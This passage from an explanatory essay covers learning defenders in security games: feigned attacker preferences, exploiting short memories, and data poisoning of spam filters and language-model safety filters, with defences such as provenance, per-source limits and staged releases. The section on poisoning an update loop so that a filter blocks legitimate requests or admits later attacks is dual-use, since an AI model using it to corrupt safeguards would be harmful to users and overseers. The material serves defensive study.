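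Neither analysis proves that patrols caused these changes. Rangers may have sent more patrols to squares where poaching was temporarily high and would have fallen the next month anyway. Poaching may also have been spreading through a district, so that patrols increased around a square shortly before poachers reached it. Randomly assigning extra patrols would rule out both explanations, so random inspections can help to measure deterrence as well as detection.

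Displacement changes how much a patrol achieves. If extra patrols reduce the number of snares in one area from 50 to 20, but the number nearby rises from 50 to 75, the park has five fewer snares, not 30 fewer. A fair evaluation has to include the surrounding area, but it would still miss poachers who move to another park or switch from snares to guns, much as card fraudsters moved to foreign cash machines after British banks introduced PINs. *Game Theory on the Ground* leaves open whether patrols reduce poaching across a whole park.

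### Fewer attacks or fewer finds?

The number of detected attacks is the number of attacks multiplied by the detection rate. If the number of snares that rangers find falls from 40 to 20, the total number of snares may have halved from 50 to 25 while rangers still find 80% of them, or there may still be 50 snares, of which rangers now find only 40%.

Field tests in north-east China show how hard it can be to interpret a fall in observed attacks. According to *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018), rangers found 22 snares in two days in October 2017 on routes chosen with the help of a predictive model. Over the next four months, they found only seven in 34 patrol shifts. The rangers attributed this mainly to a stricter national policy on poaching. They may be right, but poachers could also have moved, hidden their snares better or been less active in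 winter.

Several kinds of evidence can help to separate the explanations.

| Evidence | If attacks have fallen | If detection is worse | If attackers have moved nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of dummy snares that rangers find | Unchanged | Lower | Unchanged |
| Animals with snare injuries across the park | Fewer | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Finds on random patrols in neighbouring areas | No increase | Fewer | More |

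Dummy snares test detection only for the kinds of snare that rangers know how to make. If poachers adopt a new kind, rangers may find as many dummies as before while missing most of the real snares. Injured animals are then better evidence, because the injuries don't depend on whether rangers found the snare. Banks can use customers' disputes in a similar way, and email providers can use complaints about spam that reached the inbox. These sources also reveal only some of the attacks, so they are most useful when the fraction they reveal hasn't changed.

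### Rare severe attacks

Defenders can learn little about rare, severe attacks from a large record of minor ones, because different people may carry out the severe ones, for different reasons and in different ways. Suppose a bank records 10,000 card frauds a year, none above $5,000. Card limits and the resale value of stolen goods explain the size of these losses, but they don't affect an employee who plans to transfer $50 million. Recording another 10,000 card frauds wouldn't help the bank estimate the chance of such a transfer.

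The absence of severe attacks is also weak evidence that they are rare. If they occur independently at a constant average rate, five years without one rules out only rates above about 0.6 a year, at 95% confidence. An average of one every two years would still fit the record. The bank would need about 300 years without a severe attack to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 0.01 a year.

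Methods that learn from frequent attacks can make this worse by moving protection away from targets that nobody has attacked yet. The bank should therefore use a separate, fixed budget to protect its large transfers, for example by requiring two people to approve each one.

Minor incidents are informative when they share a step with a severe attack. If a thief uses a stolen staff password to look up a customer's address, the loss may be trivial, but the same password might have allowed a large transfer. The bank should therefore record what an attacker could have done as well as what he did.

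Data from other organisations can also help. If 200 similar banks had no such theft in five years, their combined 1,000 years of experience would put the upper limit at about 0.3% a year for each bank. This assumes that the banks face similar risks, would have noticed and disclosed a theft, and wouldn't all fall to the same attack. If all 200 use the same payment software, a single flaw could expose them all, and their records would provide much less than 1,000 years of independent evidence.

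## Can attackers exploit a defender who learns from them?

Missed attacks can distort a defender's record by accident, and attackers who know that the defender learns from them may also distort it on purpose. A thief may corrupt a company's attacker model by choosing targets that mislead it about which goods he values, so that it guards the wrong ones. Others may poison the data from which a spam filter learns. A business may report a rival's newsletters as spam so that the filter learns to block them, and a spammer may want the filter to learn something that lets his next campaign through.

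### Feigning a preference

An attacker may lose nothing by faking a preference. In the earlier example of two warehouses and one night guard, the thief values A at 4 and B at 1, and gains nothing if caught. The guard spends 80% of nights at A and 20% at B. On average, a break-in is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 to the thief at A and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 at B, so he loses nothing by always choosing B. If the company concludes that he values B at 4 and A at 1, it moves the guard to B for 80% of nights, and a break-in at A is then worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 on average.

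The thief may not need many feints. Suppose the company considers only the true values and the reversed ones, and starts out 99% sure of the true ones. Under the 80/20 schedule, it expects a thief with the true values to choose B half the time, because he has no reason to prefer either warehouse. It expects a thief with reversed values to always choose B. By Bayes' rule, each break-in at B doubles the odds of reversed values, so after seven in a row the company thinks reversed values are more likely than the true ones.

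The company can make the thief lose more from each feint by guarding A a little less. With a 70/30 schedule, a break-in is worth 1.2 at A and 0.7 at B, so the thief loses 0.5 per feint. Swapping the schedule would raise the value of a break-in at A to 2.8, a gain of 1.6. If the company waits for seven break-ins at B before it swaps, the thief loses 3.5 on feints and needs three break-ins at A to come out ahead before the company corrects its mistake. However, the company's chance of catching a thief who doesn't feint falls from almost 80% to 70%.

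The company could also limit how far it moves the guard in each update. If the first update only cuts the guard's time at A from 80% to 70%, the next break-in there is worth 1.2 to the thief instead of 3.2. But the limit would also slow the company's response when thieves' preferences really do change.

### Imitating another type of attacker

Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, studied a more patient deception in Stackelberg security games. Their defender tries a series of schedules, observes which target the attacker picks under each, and computes the best schedule against an attacker with those preferences. The attacker chooses a false set of preferences and responds to every schedule as if they were real. Some of the same researchers had already described this tactic in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019).

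The imitator keeps pretending after the defender has finished learning, so he never makes the sudden switch in the warehouse example. Gan and colleagues excluded the switch because it would reveal the deception. They also ignored what each side gains or loses while the defender is learning.

In the warehouse example, the thief could pretend to value A and B equally. The company would learn to split the guard's time evenly. Someone who valued both equally would then have no preference between them, so the thief can attack A every time without giving himself away. The guard catches him 50% of the time instead of 80%, so his average payoff per break-in is 2, which is 1.2 more than if he had shown his true values. A single break-in after a swapped schedule gains him 2.4, so pretending to have equal values is more profitable from the third break-in on.

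Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to a maximin strategy, the schedule that minimises the harm from the worst possible attack. The defender can work out this schedule from its own losses alone, so it gains nothing by learning about the attacker. The proof assumes that the attacker can imitate any set of values under which he prefers success to failure. If the maximin schedule gives every target some protection but none of them full protection, he only needs to be able to imitate an attacker whose gains equal the defender's losses.

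This kind of imitation can remove the benefit of learning, but it can't leave the defender worse off than the maximin schedule would. A sudden switch can do so, because once the schedule has been swapped, the guard catches the thief at A less often than if the company had split the guard's time evenly without trying to learn.

### Deciding in advance how to use what is learned

Gan and colleagues' remedy is for the defender to commit to a rule that sets a schedule for each set of attacker values it might learn. Suppose the company commits to guarding A on 50% of nights and B on 49% whenever a thief seems to value both warehouses equally. A thief who did value them equally would always attack B, so one who is pretending to must do the same. He then gets 0.51, less than the 0.8 he would get by showing his true values.

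However, the company can't reduce B's protection by one percentage point every time it learns from an attack. A thief who showed his true values would then face an 80/19 schedule, prefer B, and meet the guard there only 19% of the time. The rule has to account for all possible types of attacker together.

Gan and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best rule for a finite list of attacker types. For each type, it divides the defender's payoff by the payoff from a truthful attacker, and it makes the lowest of these ratios as high as possible. Under the resulting rule, no type has a reason to lie. For an unknown or infinite list, they suggest a simpler rule based on quantal response. The defender keeps the learned schedule but makes tiny changes in protection to steer the attacker at random among the targets he claims to find equally attractive. A truthful attacker loses almost nothing,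 while an imitator can no longer count on attacking the target he really wants.

The researchers measured the benefit in randomly generated games. A defender who ignored deception lost very little when the attackers' values were random, but much more when the list always included an attacker whose gains mirror the defender's losses. In the second case, the best rule recovered much of the loss, sometimes nearly all of it, while the simpler rule usually recovered some, but less. The researchers think such an attacker is natural in security. That seems right for saboteurs but less so for thieves, since the resale value of stolen goods can differ greatly from what the loss costs their owner.

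### Making lies expensive

Learning can still help a defender whose attackers may try to deceive it. A seller who faces one patient buyer can't earn more by adjusting the price to the buyer's past choices than by always charging the best fixed price, because the buyer will refuse good offers to get better ones later. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) proves that this well-known result is an exception. In games with random payoffs, the probability that learning helps approaches one as the number of possible types grows.

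The defender in their proof follows the best schedule that doesn't use learning until the last round, and only then uses what the attacker has revealed. An attacker who lied would bear the loss from lying in every round but benefit only in the last. Because the defender also benefits from learning only in that round, the proof shows that learning can help but not that it helps much. It doesn't cover a schedule like 80/20, under which an attacker loses nothing by lying. The result also concerns the defender's average payoff, and Albert and colleagues infer from other work that learning generally doesn't help a defender who plans for the worst case.

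Delay can have a similar effect if the attacker is impatient. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, assume that he values a payoff in the next round at only γ times the same payoff now, where γ is less than 1. If the defender waits D rounds before using any observation, the most he would sacrifice now to mislead the defender is:

`ε = γ^D / (1 − γ)`

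Payoffs in this model lie between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a delay of 44 rounds brings the largest sacrifice worth making for the attacker below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, it takes 688 rounds. The researchers prove that a defender who processes observations in delayed batches can still learn a nearly optimal schedule, but they didn't test this in the field. A delay of 44 rounds might suit a yearly review of patrol routes, but it would be far too slow for repairing a spam filter, because the spammer could use the same trick throughout the delay.

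Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, estimate how much manipulation harms a leader who sets incentives for a follower while learning his preferences. The follower has a limited budget for departing from his best immediate choice. The leader's worst-case regret grows roughly in proportion to that budget, up to a limit set by the number of rounds. Without manipulation, it grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. They also found a case in which a little manipulation helped the leader by offsetting a bias in her estimates. The game does not model security, but it supports the idea that a defender should consider how much an attacker must sacrifice to send a false signal.

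### Exploiting a short memory

An attacker who knows how many past attacks a defender considers can exploit that too. In *MORSHED*, Abdallah, Khalil and colleagues (2020) simulated a defender who divides a security budget according to how often attackers used each route in the last N attacks. One attacker repeats the same route, one picks at random, and an adaptive one picks the route used least in those N attacks. The table gives the probability that an attack succeeds. The fixed plan in the table protects the smallest set of steps that cuts attackers off from their target.

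| Simulated system | Fixed plan, adaptive attacker | Learning, repeating attacker | Learning, random attacker | Learning, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial control | 3.5% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 3.5% |
| Distributed energy | 9.1% | 3.7% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Internet telephony | 35.4% | 8.4% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| Online shop | 13.9% | 0.7% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| Power grid | 44.8% | 8.6% | 16.8% | 18.6% |

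Learning works very well against an attacker who repeats himself. Against the adaptive attacker, it gave no benefit in the industrial control system and a modest one in most of the others, but it more than halved his success rate in the power grid. In three of the five systems, the adaptive attacker did no better than the attacker who chose at random, so most of his advantage seems to have come from being unpredictable.

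A more deliberate attacker could probably do better. Suppose the company divides the guard's time in proportion to the last ten break-ins. After ten break-ins at B, the guard would spend all their time there, and the thief could break into A unopposed. If the company also counted 100 earlier break-ins at A, the ten at B would only cut the guard's time at A from 100% to 91%.

A longer memory slows the defender's response to real changes and doesn't fully prevent exploitation. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) considers a learner that scores its options from its whole history, much like the bandit method for planning patrols. An opponent can build up a misleading history and then change behaviour.

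Low regret doesn't rule out exploitation either, because regret is calculated on the attacks that happened, and a different way of learning might have led to different attacks. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) therefore uses a separate test. A learning algorithm is manipulable if, in some game, an opponent can keep earning more against it than they would by committing to one strategy against a player who makes the best response to that strategy.

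### Poisoning the data

Researchers have known for two decades that attackers can corrupt automatic updates. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, studied programs that write detection rules for worms, which are malware that spreads by itself. The designers had allowed for accidental errors in the suspicious traffic the programs learned from, but an attacker could add misleading traffic on purpose. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the SpamBayes spam filter useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. They could also stop a victim from receiving particular emails.

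The problem has returned with language models. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker who supplies a small share of the examples used by an update loop such as Rapid Response can make the resulting filter block legitimate requests or accept later attacks.

Huang and colleagues tested two protections. The first, a language model that screened incoming reports, missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the genuine ones. At these rates, if 20 of 1,000 reports were poisoned, about two would get through and the defender would lose about 37 genuine reports. Screening probably adds little delay, since a model can check a report in seconds.

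The second protection replaced the model that writes variants of each attack with one hardened against manipulation. In a test where the poisoned filter had blocked 98% of legitimate questions on one subject, the replacement reduced that to zero. The hardened model need not add delay once it is in place, but it might write less useful variants. Both tests used fixed attacks, and the researchers expect an adaptive attacker to do better.

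They argue that an update loop can't combine fast adaptation, good generalisation and resistance to poisoning. This judgement is based on their experiments and hasn't been proved, but it is a good reason to look at how much time each further protection takes. Their experiments didn't cover the measures below. Sangfor already uses staff approval and release tests, but its published scores don't measure how well the process resists poisoning.

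### Controlling what enters the loop

Provenance means a record of where each report came from. The defender stores the account that sent it, the time, any independent confirmation and every training example derived from it. Software can do this automatically with almost no delay. The record doesn't stop poisoning by itself, but it lets the defender give more weight to reports that a second source confirms, such as a decoy address or a disputed payment. Waiting for confirmation would add delay, so it makes more sense for unfamiliar sources than for those with a long history of accurate reports.

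Limiting each source's influence makes poisoning harder. Suppose an email provider retrains on 1,000 reports a day and one account sends 300 of them. If the provider uses at most five reports per account, that account's share falls from 30% to 0.7%, and the attacker needs 60 accounts to get back to 30%. If accounts are free, the attacker can open that many, so the provider should also apply the limit to groups of accounts that share a payment method or were created together. If a program turns each report into many variants, those should count toward the limit too.

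The limit adds no delay when many people report the same attack. It can slow the response when only one person has seen the attack, such as a researcher who sends 50 examples of a new technique. The provider could let staff lift the limit for people they know.

Human review can catch reports that make no sense as attacks, but Huang and colleagues point out that poisoned and genuine reports can look alike. Reading 1,000 reports at a minute each takes almost 17 hours. Reading a random sample of 100 takes less than two, but if 1% of the reports are poisoned, the sample has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Reviewers would do better to start with reports from new sources and those that change the filter most. Staff work is only a small part of each update at Sangfor, so careful review need not make up most of the response delay.

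### Controlling what leaves it

A fixed test set is a collection of legitimate messages and known attacks that outside reports cannot alter. The defender runs every new filter on it before release, which usually takes minutes or hours. An overall score can hide a targeted attack. If messages on one subject make up 0.1% of legitimate mail, a filter that blocks all of them raises the overall false positive rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A set with 100 messages on each of 200 subjects would make the same failure obvious. Fixed tests are weaker against poisoning that lets later attacks through, because the defender doesn't know what those attacks will look like.

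The same set can help find the poisoned reports. RONI, a defence proposed for SpamBayes, trains the filter with and without a message and rejects the message if it makes the results worse. Van Gasse (2008), in *interesting paper*, quotes a suggestion on the filter's mailing list to adopt RONI against the less targeted attacks. RONI is less likely to help a victim whose particular emails aren't in the test set. It is also slow for large models. If training takes an hour, testing 1,000 reports separately takes 1,000 hours of computing, while testing them in 20 groups by source takes 20 hours.

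In a staged release, the provider gives the new filter to a few users before everyone else. Suppose a provider handles a million legitimate messages a day, and an update doubles the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. If 1% of the mail goes through the new filter, it would wrongly block about 20 messages a day instead of 10. The provider could find the problem sooner by running the new filter on all mail while the old one still makes the decisions. In an hour, the new filter would flag about 83 legitimate messages, and the old one about 42. The provider would still need people to check a sample of the flagged messages, since it doesn't know which ones are legitimate.

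Rolling back to an earlier version adds no delay before release and shortens the harm from a bad update, but it reopens the weakness that the update fixed. The provider should therefore keep urgent blocking rules separate from the trained filter, so that they survive a rollback. It also has to remove the poisoned examples, or the next round of training will bring the problem back. Removing their influence is easier in a system like Sangfor's, which trains every version from the original base model, than in one that keeps adjusting the previous version.

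### When are the checks worth the delay?

Suppose a spam campaign gets 10,000 messages a day through, and a staged release would delay the fix by one day. A poisoned update would block 5% of the provider's million legitimate daily messages, or 50,000 a day. If the provider considers a lost message 20 times as harmful as a delivered spam message, each day of the poisoned update is as harmful as 1 million delivered spam messages. A staged release that would prevent one day of this harm is worthwhile when the chance of poisoning is above 1%.

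The provider can reduce the harm from waiting by blocking exact copies of the spam immediately. If this stops 90% of the campaign, the threshold falls to 0.1%. However, someone could report a rival's newsletter to get it blocked. To limit this, the provider could exempt senders with a long record of legitimate mail and let each block expire after a day unless staff confirm it.

If a language model is giving out instructions for a weapon, the developer should instead release a strict filter at once and run the slower checks while the filter is in use. It can then loosen or roll back whatever turns out to block legitimate requests. This order is safer because the developer can restore access for people it wrongly refuses, but it can't take the instructions back.
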